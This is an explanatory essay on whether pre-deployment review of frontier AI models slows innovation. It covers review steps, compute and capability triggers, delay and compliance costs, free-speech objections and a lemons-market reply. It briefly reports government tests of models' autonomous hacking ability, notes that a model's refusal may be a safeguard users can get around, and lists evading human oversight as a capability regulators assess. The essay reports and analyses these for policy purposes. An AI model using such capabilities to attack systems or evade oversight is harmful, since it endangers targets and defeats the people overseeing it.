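# Do Pre-Deployment Gates for AI Slow Innovation? The Objection, and the Reply from Accurate Capability Identification

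## What is a pre-deployment gate?

A pre-deployment gate is a check that an AI system must pass before its developer releases it, run by someone with the power to refuse the release, delay it or attach conditions. Aircraft and medicines have gone through checks like this for decades. Checks on AI are less consistent. Some companies run their own gates, some governments examine new models by agreement with the developers, and some researchers and legislators have proposed requiring a license for the most capable models. Most of the argument is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

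The common objection to gates is that they slow innovation by delaying or blocking systems that would have done more good than harm. This mistake is a false refusal, while releasing a system that does more harm than good is a false approval. One reply is that many false refusals do happen, but because nobody has worked out, or correctly described, what the system can do. On that view, better descriptions would let reviewers approve more systems.

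### The steps of a gate

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for US regulation, is a convenient guide to the steps because it is based on a gate already in use, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for approving new types of airplane. In the proposal, a hypothetical federal agency follows each AI model from the first plans to public use.

A gate starts with a trigger, a fact about a system that brings it under review. Here the trigger is a plan to use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training. The developer reports the planned figure before training begins. The agency doesn't contact most developers below the threshold again, though it can review a smaller model with an unusual design.

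While the model trains, the agency lists the requirements for legal release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) say the experiments should measure which dangerous capabilities the model has or could have, and how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. They also want outside experts to test the model, with enough access and time to do it properly, because a shallow audit can give false assurance.

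*Certified Safe* would have a board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts judge large projects. The standard is its list of requirements, but *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a sufficiently comprehensive list will be hard to write for a technology whose risks are new. Anderljung and colleagues use a broader standard, severe risk to public safety, and measure that risk against what people could already do without the model. If instructions for making a weapon are easy to find, only the extra help from the model counts. They add that the decision should weigh the benefits of release as well as the risk. This matters because a reviewer who looks only at risk cannot notice a false refusal.

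The decision can have more outcomes than yes or no, and Anderljung and colleagues sketch four. In the table, "weights" means the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and "fine-tuning" means further training that adapts the model to a narrower purpose.

| Finding | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later enhancements | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release, with no extra restrictions under frontier rules |
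| No severe risk found, but a lot of uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature at a human level but has no new insights | Release with careful monitoring and limits on who may receive the weights; possibly reclassify after about 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses, safe in others | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also help a pathogen escape them | Release with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and bans on certain applications |
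| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; guard the model against theft and consider deleting it |

A reviewer can also stage a release, letting vetted users in first and the public later.

Models still need checking after approval, because users find abilities that testers missed, and fine-tuning or new software tools can add others. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a light reassessment about every three months, another before any large update, and a way to withdraw a model quickly. A developer that has published the weights can no longer withdraw the model, because anyone may have a copy. Aviation regulators can also act after approval. In 2024 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors had checked it.

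### Who runs the gate

A developer can run its own pre-deployment gate. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which extra safeguards apply. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, because of its hacking ability.

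The company that builds the model also decides whether the model passes, and can change the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework in August. A company can also set gates at points other than public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and external release.

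In a voluntary government review, officials examine a model with the developer's consent. For example, the framework in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) invites US developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before other trusted partners get them.

Licensing, which *Certified Safe* calls approval regulation, makes release unlawful until an authority permits it. Ordinary enforcement punishes a breach after it happens, whereas licensing requires the developer to show compliance beforehand. The requirement can apply to deployment alone or to development as well. Anderljung and colleagues see a case for development licenses because thieves can take a model before release, and because companies often use models internally or test them on a small scale long before public release. They point out that experimental aircraft in the US already need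 a special certificate before they can be tested.

The idea of licensing frontier models entered US politics in 2023. That April, Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, told a Senate hearing on AI in defense that the country needed "a licensing regime". After a Senate hearing in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework that September.

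*Frontier AI Regulation*, the best-known early case for licensing, was published the same year, and its many contributors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It treats licensing as one option among several and limits it to "the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. The paper already contains a version of the objection to licensing, warning that applying it to the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that regulation might thwart innovation, including safety research, and strengthen incumbents.

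### What sets off a review

The 10²⁶ figure in *Certified Safe* is a compute threshold, which uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability. It is practical because developers can estimate the number before they start and an outsider can verify it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, used the same figure and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under those duties, and doubted that the threshold would stay appropriate.

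Proxies can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold. Such models gain ability from the computation they use while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

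A capability trigger, such as OpenAI's thresholds, applies when a system can do a particular thing, so it doesn't rely on a proxy. But someone has to test the system to know whether the rules cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can yet write such triggers well, because experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and those properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

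Regulators can instead look at intended use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the same classification ability carries different weight in health care and in entertainment recommendations. Under a use trigger, regulators would review a hospital tool but not a film recommender, even if both used the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the developer's size, such as its annual spending on AI research or computing. This is easier to administer when models change quickly, but it doesn't assess individual models, and a small firm with a dangerous system would escape it.

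A single company can use more than one trigger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet duties under Californian and EU law, follows the legal definitions of a covered model, including compute thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

### What it takes to describe a capability

A capability is what a system can do on a stated task, under stated conditions, when properly tested. Capability identification means stating the task, the conditions, the level of performance and the evidence.

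"This model is good at cybersecurity" is no use to a reviewer because it specifies no task, conditions, level or evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made a claim that specifies all four in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. That success rate on tasks of that length is the level. The task is to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems similar to those in AISI's test set. The conditions include a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task and a simple software setup around the model. The evidence is a set of test runs, with human timings for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the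 rest. Someone who doubted the claim could rerun the tests to check it.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a high jumper to explain why the level matters. Knowing that an athlete can clear two meters lets you predict what will happen at three. But knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of all attempts tells you very little unless you also know where the bar was. Many benchmark scores are like the 85% figure. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that inferring a capability from even a well-described score requires the tester to already have some theory of what being capable consists of.

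A description can overstate or understate what a system can do, and the same set of tests can lead to either error. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, covers a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model, also from Anthropic, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. These results don't show that the model could take over a well-defended company, and AISI declined to draw that conclusion.

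The same model failed a second simulation, which centered on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise. The failure therefore didn't show that the model was unable to attack industrial systems. By May, a newer version had finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Overstating a hazardous capability makes false refusals or needless conditions more likely, while understating it makes false approvals more likely. For a capability that people want, such as accurate diagnosis, the effects are reversed. People who test for hazards mostly guard against understatement. METR (2025), a research non-profit, wrote a sample safety framework for developers that calls for using the best available techniques to draw out a model's abilities, and for adding safety margins. This is sensible where missing a hazard could be catastrophic, but the margins also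 deliberately make refusals more likely.

Capability, which is what a system can do, is easy to confuse with propensity, which is what it tends to do. According to the law firm BCLP, the EU's code of practice lists offensive hacking and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities, and lawlessness and unreliable performance as propensities. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers must examine both. AISI had explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack, so the results are evidence about the model's capability but don't show whether it would attack anyone unprompted.

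A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use of a capability the system has. A model's refusal to write an attack program may be the result of a safeguard, and a tester who recorded it as inability would understate what the model could do for a user who got around the refusal. A customer may also be able to do less with a model than its capabilities would allow. OpenAI describes Astra at the Critical level as able, "with the right tools and access", to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. What a particular customer can do with Astra depends on which tools and access the company supplies and which requests it blocks.

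## How could a gate slow innovation?

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published that May, makes the clearest recent case against such a rule. Castro accepts that the security risks of frontier models are real, and wants Congress to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests models with their developers' agreement. So Castro and the supporters of gates largely agree about testing, but disagree about whether the government should be able to refuse a release. The cost of tests that companies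 would run anyway therefore doesn't count against a gate.

### Delay

Castro points out that companies often develop models in months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. A model held in review that long would be obsolete.

Much shorter delays could matter too. Dean Ball, who wrote the proposal for size-based triggers with Ramakrishnan, explained why in a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026). Frontier models cost an enormous amount to train, and labs recover a significant part of that cost in the few months after release. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the time a lab has to earn back what it spent. Ball has an interest in the matter because he has joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), but readers can check his argument with simple arithmetic.

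Suppose a model earns most on its first day, and its revenue then falls in a straight line to zero over T days. On a graph, the total revenue is the area of a triangle. Now suppose a review delays the launch by d days while competitors keep to their own schedule, so that revenue still reaches zero on the original date. What remains is a smaller triangle of the same shape, and the developer's share of the original revenue is

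share kept = ((T − d)/T)²

With a 26-week (182-day) window, a 30-day delay loses about 30% of the revenue and a 90-day delay about 74%. The losses are this large because the delay removes the most profitable days. They depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Revenue lost to a 30-day delay | Revenue lost to a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue falls steadily to zero over a fixed 26 weeks | 30% | 74% |
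| Revenue falls steadily to zero over a fixed 52 weeks | 16% | 43% |
| Revenue stays level for a fixed 26 weeks, then stops | 16% | 49% |
| The 26 weeks begin on the day of release, whenever that is | None, though the money arrives later | None, though the money arrives later |

The last row is more accurate if every competitor has to wait equally long. All the figures cover only what a model earns while it is at the frontier. If half of a model's earnings come later, the losses are half as large a share of its total earnings.

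A long review can also cause only a short delay. Developers test their own models before release, and if the government starts its review at the same time, only the days beyond the company's testing push back the launch. A 30-day review that starts alongside three weeks of company testing delays the release by 9 days, and the developer loses about 10% of revenue under the assumptions in the first row. If the company's tests also take 30 days, the review causes no delay and the developer loses no revenue.

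Under the June 2026 executive order, trusted partners usually get access after the government's 30 days and before public release, so Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that developers can wait longer than 30 days to reach the open market.

Even when a delay reduces a developer's revenue, society may lose less than the developer does, because some customers will buy a competitor's model in the meantime. The developer loses the whole sale, but those customers lose only the difference in quality between the two models. The formula is therefore better evidence about a company's incentive to train its next model than about harm to users.

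### Compliance costs

A review takes lawyers, paperwork and testing staff, and many of these costs are about the same for small and large developers. A $5 million bill is 5% of a $100 million budget but only 0.05% of a $10 billion budget. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, argue that such costs keep new firms out of the market.

Large firms may also steer regulators toward the firms' own interests, which economists call regulatory capture. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues, pointed out that many of the people proposing licenses had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organizations funded by investors in those companies. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Stout praised the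 2026 executive order for rejecting mandatory licenses but warned that its voluntary review could still come to favor incumbents.

A high trigger spares small developers most of the cost. A company that can pay for a $100 million training run, the minimum in SB 1047, can also pay for a review. At that level, the price of computing is a bigger barrier to newcomers than the paperwork. But a trigger set at a fixed amount of computation will reach smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, so someone has to keep raising it.

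Capture is harder to prevent. The affiliations of the people who proposed licensing are a reason to check their arguments carefully, though they don't show that the arguments are wrong. A captured reviewer could approve large companies' models too easily, as well as delay their rivals' models.

### Evidence from labor and privacy rules

Two large studies suggest how much regulation can reduce innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examined French labor law, which becomes much stricter when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The study followed 182,347 firms that had 10 to 100 employees when they entered the data, covering 1994 to 2007, and used patents to measure innovation. Larger firms were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with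 a patent dropped suddenly just below 50 employees.

Firms of that size might have been unusual for some other reason, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Exporters usually patented more. Those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as you'd expect if they were reluctant to grow past the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues fitted an economic model to these data and estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The rules reduced only incremental patents. A firm has little reason to cross the threshold for a small improvement, but a major invention can still be worth crossing it for. Other studies they review reach conflicting conclusions about whether job-protection laws reduce innovation at all.

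The behavior at the threshold probably carries over to AI. A developer planning to use slightly more than 10²⁶ operations might train a smaller model to avoid review. But the 5.7% figure doesn't apply to a frontier gate, because it describes a permanent burden on firms throughout an economy and was estimated from a sample without the largest French companies. A frontier gate mainly targets a few very large developers that are already well past the threshold and would pay for each model they submit.

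*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported a far bigger effect from the GDPR, the EU privacy law in force since May 2018. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

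The missing apps included good ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters them from unpromising projects also prevents some successes. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of their surplus (the value they get from apps beyond what they pay), not counting any benefit from better privacy.

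Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the claim about disappearing apps. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day, well before the law took effect. Apple's store came under the same law but had no comparable drop. Google's removals convincingly explain many of the exits, but they explain the shortage of new apps less well, because Janßen and colleagues found that arrivals also fell by half on Apple's store. However, the law covers any company that handles EU residents' data, so researchers had no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison, and a general slowdown in the app business could account for some of the decline.

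The GDPR didn't require approval to launch an app, and the app market has a huge number of products, most of them small. A gate for a few frontier developers couldn't remove products on that scale. The finding about unpredictable success is more relevant to a gate with a low threshold, which would cover start-ups and university projects whose value nobody can judge in advance. It also matters for companies that build on frontier models, since delaying a model delays their products.

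### Uncertainty

Companies can plan around a delay if they know how long it will be. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. The government still had not published its framework in October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers. Ball also thinks restricted access threatens investment. Companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI services to almost the whole world, and nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved customers.

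These are good objections to an unpublished set of rules. A gate with published criteria and a deadline would create much less uncertainty, and some companies might prefer one to the situation in 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described some in the industry as yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation. Companies had faced surprises even without a licensing law. According to Ball, the government imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice.

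Fruits and colleagues make another argument from uncertainty, this one about what regulators know. They say that waiting has an "option value" early in a technology's life, because regulators can see what goes wrong and then write better rules. Their model is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from regulating passenger safety until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, and the industry grew to include reusable rockets and private space stations.

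But the FAA kept its power to license launches throughout that time to protect the general public, so commercial spaceflight developed with a gate in place. Congress relaxed the rules only for passengers, who had to give informed consent, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would not have consented to the risk. Option value can also be a reason to delay a release. Fruits and colleagues cite a 1974 paper for the idea, by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, which is about preserving natural environments, where development is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is similarly irreversible.

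### Political use of the power to refuse

Castro expects technical decisions to become political once a release needs the government's permission. Officials could delay a company's next product, or demand changes to it, for reasons unrelated to safety. Castro asks readers to imagine how Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War would have gone if the government had been able to hold up all of the company's commercial releases. Castro expects that AI companies under such a system would put more effort into staying on good terms with regulators and less into their technology.

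People with very different politics share this concern. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. The liberal Center for American Progress objected that President Trump had taken control of frontier releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

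Both described a government acting without a licensing statute. A statute could list the permitted grounds for refusal, require written reasons and give developers a right of appeal. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a US agency would need new legislation in any case, because courts expect Congress to authorize such important powers clearly.

Legal limits would weaken the government's leverage but not remove it. An official who cannot lawfully refuse a model for political reasons may still be able to ask for another month of tests, which can be expensive for the developer. This is a strong reason to have a deadline that the reviewer cannot extend at will.

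### The free-speech argument

In the US, the objection also has a constitutional version. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, the blocking of speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterward. Castro considers AI models closer to publishing than to medicines, and notes that US law generally deals with fraud and defamation after publication. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, goes further and argues that language models are models of expressive activity, and so have a case for being treated as "pure speech". If they were, a restriction on them would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply.

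The best-known earlier case concerns encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and challenged rules that required a license to export such software. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that software could be speech. Mark and Scher stress that the case never became binding precedent and that it involved a program used directly in academic research.

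Most of the legal replies depend on the difference between a program's source code and a model's weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, but *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous things they enable people to do, without targeting any message. On the separate question of the text a model produces, Salib argues that it belongs in categories that receive weaker protection, such as loudspeakers and other tools for speech.

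Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for model releases, even if the First Amendment applies. They are much less confident about a law that classified AI research as secret. To defend such a law, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

The law on whether model weights are speech remains unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed period and bear the burden of proof, and the filmmaker had to be able to get a prompt court ruling. In AI licensing, the same protections would help with delay and political pressure, so developers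 would benefit even if courts decided that weights are not speech.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Castro also argues that a US gate would burden American companies while developers elsewhere carried on. People could download foreign models with published weights. Castro compares this to restrictions on encryption, which would do little to stop determined criminals from getting encryption from another source. A recent example of such a model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even skeptical observers put it "pretty much on par" with competing models.

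A US gate could solve part of this problem by covering every model sold in the country, wherever the seller is based, much as the GDPR applies to foreign companies that handle EU residents' data. Chinese developers also have rules to follow at home. But neither set of rules would stop someone in the US from downloading weights that are already online.

How much that matters depends on what the best downloadable model can do. If it is as dangerous as the model under review, refusing the new model achieves very little. A reviewer who followed Anderljung and colleagues and counted only the additional help a new model gives would then have a good reason to approve it. The migration argument is therefore strongest against a gate that ignores what is already available.

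If the downloadable models are several months behind the strongest ones, delaying a release can still be useful. Castro wants the country to concentrate on repairing insecure software, and staged access would give the people doing the repairs a head start with the strongest tools. That benefit lasts only until an open model catches up, so it can justify delaying a release for months but not refusing it indefinitely.

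### A bias toward caution

If a reviewer approves a model and criminals use it to shut down a power grid, everyone will know about the mistake, but probably nobody will know if the reviewer blocks a model that would have helped scientists find a new drug. So officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to refuse too often. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that regulators of earlier information technologies tended to be too restrictive. The paper opposes licensing chatbots for harms such as misinformation, which competing sources can correct, but those sources would be of little use against a cyberattack.

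A false refusal may not appear in the records as a refusal. Fruits and colleagues describe how General Motors asked the US road-safety regulator in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving car from rules written for human drivers. The agency spent 15 months on the petition before asking for public comment, and it still had not decided when the company gave up in 2020.

Some caution is justified, and a small calculation can distinguish it from bias. Suppose a model has a probability p of causing harm H, and otherwise produces a benefit B. Releasing it is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)B is greater than pH. If the possible harm is nine times the benefit, a fair reviewer should refuse any model with more than a 10% chance of causing it. A reviewer who counts all of the harm but only a fifth of the benefit will refuse any model above about 2%. This bias blocks models between about 2% and 10% that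 would do more good than harm on average.

Reviewers of frontier AI will at least hear objections when they block or delay a release. The developer of a finished model usually has the money and the motive to complain, and similar products already on sale give the public some idea of what it is missing. Developers are also biased, because they collect the revenue from a release but pay for only part of any damage. Requiring reviewers to weigh benefits as well as risks, as Anderljung and colleagues propose, would help correct the reviewers' bias toward caution. It would help least with models that companies never train because they expect a refusal, since reviewers would have no application to consider.

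## Can accurate capability identification lead to more deployment?

A gate takes time and money, but it also produces information about what systems can do. The reply to the objection is that this information brings more good systems into use. Customers buy more readily when they know what they are getting, and officials who can pick out the dangerous systems have less reason to restrict the others.

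No single work seems to make the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. Premises 1 to 3, on markets, come from economics, and premises 4 and 5, on regulation, come mostly from writing on AI governance.

1. Buyers often can't tell a good AI system from a bad one before they pay for it.
2. Buyers in that position pay less or stay away, so some good systems go unsold.
3. Accurate descriptions let buyers tell the systems apart, so they buy more of the good ones.
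4. Reviewers who can't tell dangerous systems from safe ones restrict all of them.
5. Accurate tests let reviewers release most of the safe ones.
6. A pre-deployment gate supplies accurate descriptions that buyers and reviewers would otherwise lack.

Without premise 6, the argument supports testing AI systems, which Castro also favors, but it doesn't support giving anyone the power to refuse a release.

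### When buyers can't judge quality

The second premise comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars to show how ignorance about quality can stop people from trading. A lemon is a defective car. The owner knows from driving the car whether it is a lemon, but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the Nobel Prize that Akerlof shared, gives a simple version with two levels of quality. To illustrate it with made-up numbers, suppose 100 companies each offer one customer a program that answers support calls, and half of the programs are good. A good program is worth $100 a month to the customer, and its seller needs at least $80 to stay in business. A bad one is worth $20, and its seller needs $10.

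A customer who can't tell good programs from bad ones expects the average value, $60 a month, and won't pay more. The sellers of good programs need $80, so they leave. Customers then realize that only bad programs are left and will pay at most $20. The 50 good programs go unsold, although each was worth $20 a month more to a customer than its seller needed. If customers could recognize quality, all 100 programs would sell, and the total gain to buyers and sellers would be $1,500 a month instead of $500.

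The result depends on the share of programs that are good. If that share is g, an uninformed customer will pay up to 20 + 80g dollars, which reaches $80 when g is 75%. Above 75%, every program sells anyway, so better descriptions would change the prices but wouldn't add any sales.

In Akerlof's example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars they value at less than 1. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to buyers, and nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, because owners also withdraw the better cars when the price falls.

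Akerlof's lemons model fits AI products only partly. It requires the seller to know more than the buyer. Akerlof showed that when both have the same estimate of a car's quality, they can trade at a price that reflects the estimate. Developers of frontier models often don't know everything their models can do, and ignorance that they share with their customers doesn't produce a lemons problem. Software also costs little to copy, so a company might keep selling a program it has already written at a low price, whereas the owner of a good car would keep the car. But the low price would make the company less willing to write another program.

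Markets also have their own remedies, among which Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing. He pointed out that customers can retaliate against a brand that disappoints them by no longer buying from it. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot from a famous company can cancel after a week. The lemons problem is therefore probably mild for the best-known frontier models and worse for specialized products from small, little-known companies. Those companies have the most to gain from a trusted test result, which a start-up without a reputation could use to compete with a company that has one. This partly offsets the argument that compliance costs favor incumbents.

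A test result helps only if bad products can't easily get the same one. Michael Spence showed that a signal of quality works only when it costs good sellers sufficiently less than bad ones. If any company can buy a certificate, customers learn nothing from it.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies the lemons model to AI. It describes a user study that simulates a market of good systems and lemons, and varies how much people can learn about each system before they rely on it. It argues that full disclosure solves the problem, and that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if low-accuracy labels reliably mark the lemons. But reducing harmful adoption means that people use fewer bad systems, so good information can improve the selection of systems in use while shrinking their total number. A supporter of the reply should be clear about whether they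 are promising more deployment or better selection.

### Misleading claims about AI products

Regulators have found many buyers who couldn't judge an AI product for themselves. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, the company never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and didn't hire lawyers to check its legal features. In January 2025, the commission approved a final order that required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from comparing the service to a real lawyer without enough evidence.

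Another company, Workado, advertised a program as "98 percent" accurate at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC said that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, about as good as a coin toss. It alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. Workado therefore advertised the figure without a condition that buyers needed to know, the kind of text it applied to. The FTC has since finalized its order against Workado. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) also finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over claims about an "Active Listening" marketing service.

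Investors have had similar trouble. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers over "AI washing", its term for false claims about using AI. Delphia had advertised AI that could predict which companies were about to succeed, but the SEC found that Delphia didn't have the capabilities it described. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The firms paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

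The most extreme allegations concern Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million according to the SEC (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's survey of such cases, reports that Saniger claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% for an AI that completed purchases by itself. Prosecutors say that the real automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a call center placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Staff also allegedly gave investors' orders priority so that they would go through smoothly. If so, an investor who tried the app before investing would have gotten a false impression of how well it worked.

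These cases support the first premise, but because regulators chose them, they can't show how common the problem is. Private class actions over AI claims rose from 7 in 2023 to 16 in 2025, according to a count cited by Quinn Emanuel. The increase could reflect more deception or just more AI companies to sue.

These cases are weaker evidence that good products go unsold. An FTC official, Chris Mufarrige, said in the Workado case that misleading claims hurt competition by making it harder for honest AI companies to find customers. This is close to Akerlof's argument, but the announcement didn't estimate lost sales. The cases directly document people buying bad products, which is too much deployment.

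None of them needed a pre-deployment gate, either. The Workado order lets the company keep selling its detector but requires it to have reliable evidence before it makes a claim about effectiveness. This check on advertising gives buyers a better description without delaying the product. A frontier gate might not help these buyers, since it mostly tests for hazards. A hospital can't learn from a hacking test whether a model reads X-rays accurately.

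### Buyers who understand a system and still reject it

Accurate capability identification may not always lead to more deployment. In a mathematical model from *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), firms sometimes do better by turning down a more capable system, even though they know exactly how capable it is.

The explanation is access. An AI agent that can only read a public website is not very useful, and an attacker who hijacks it can't do much damage. If the agent can read patient records and change appointments, it is more useful and also more dangerous in the wrong hands. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more access, because their security controls haven't caught up. The firm's profit is

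profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

where α is how widely the firm deploys AI, θ is the system's capability, μ is how ready the firm is to use it, d is spending on security and λ is how costly a breach would be. The first two terms are the gain from AI minus the growing cost of reorganizing work around it. In the third, the probability of a breach multiplies the damage. Capability appears in both the gain and the damage, so an improvement pushes profit in both directions.

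When λθ is greater than 1, it pays to spend money on security, and the best level of deployment turns out to be

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The firm's profit is then α²/2. Choi compared an old system (θ = 0.5) with a new one (θ = 2). He set μ at 2 and chose λ for each industry using IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach.

| Industry | Breach cost (λ) | Value to the firm with the old system | With the new system | Upgrade? |
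|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 | No |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | No |

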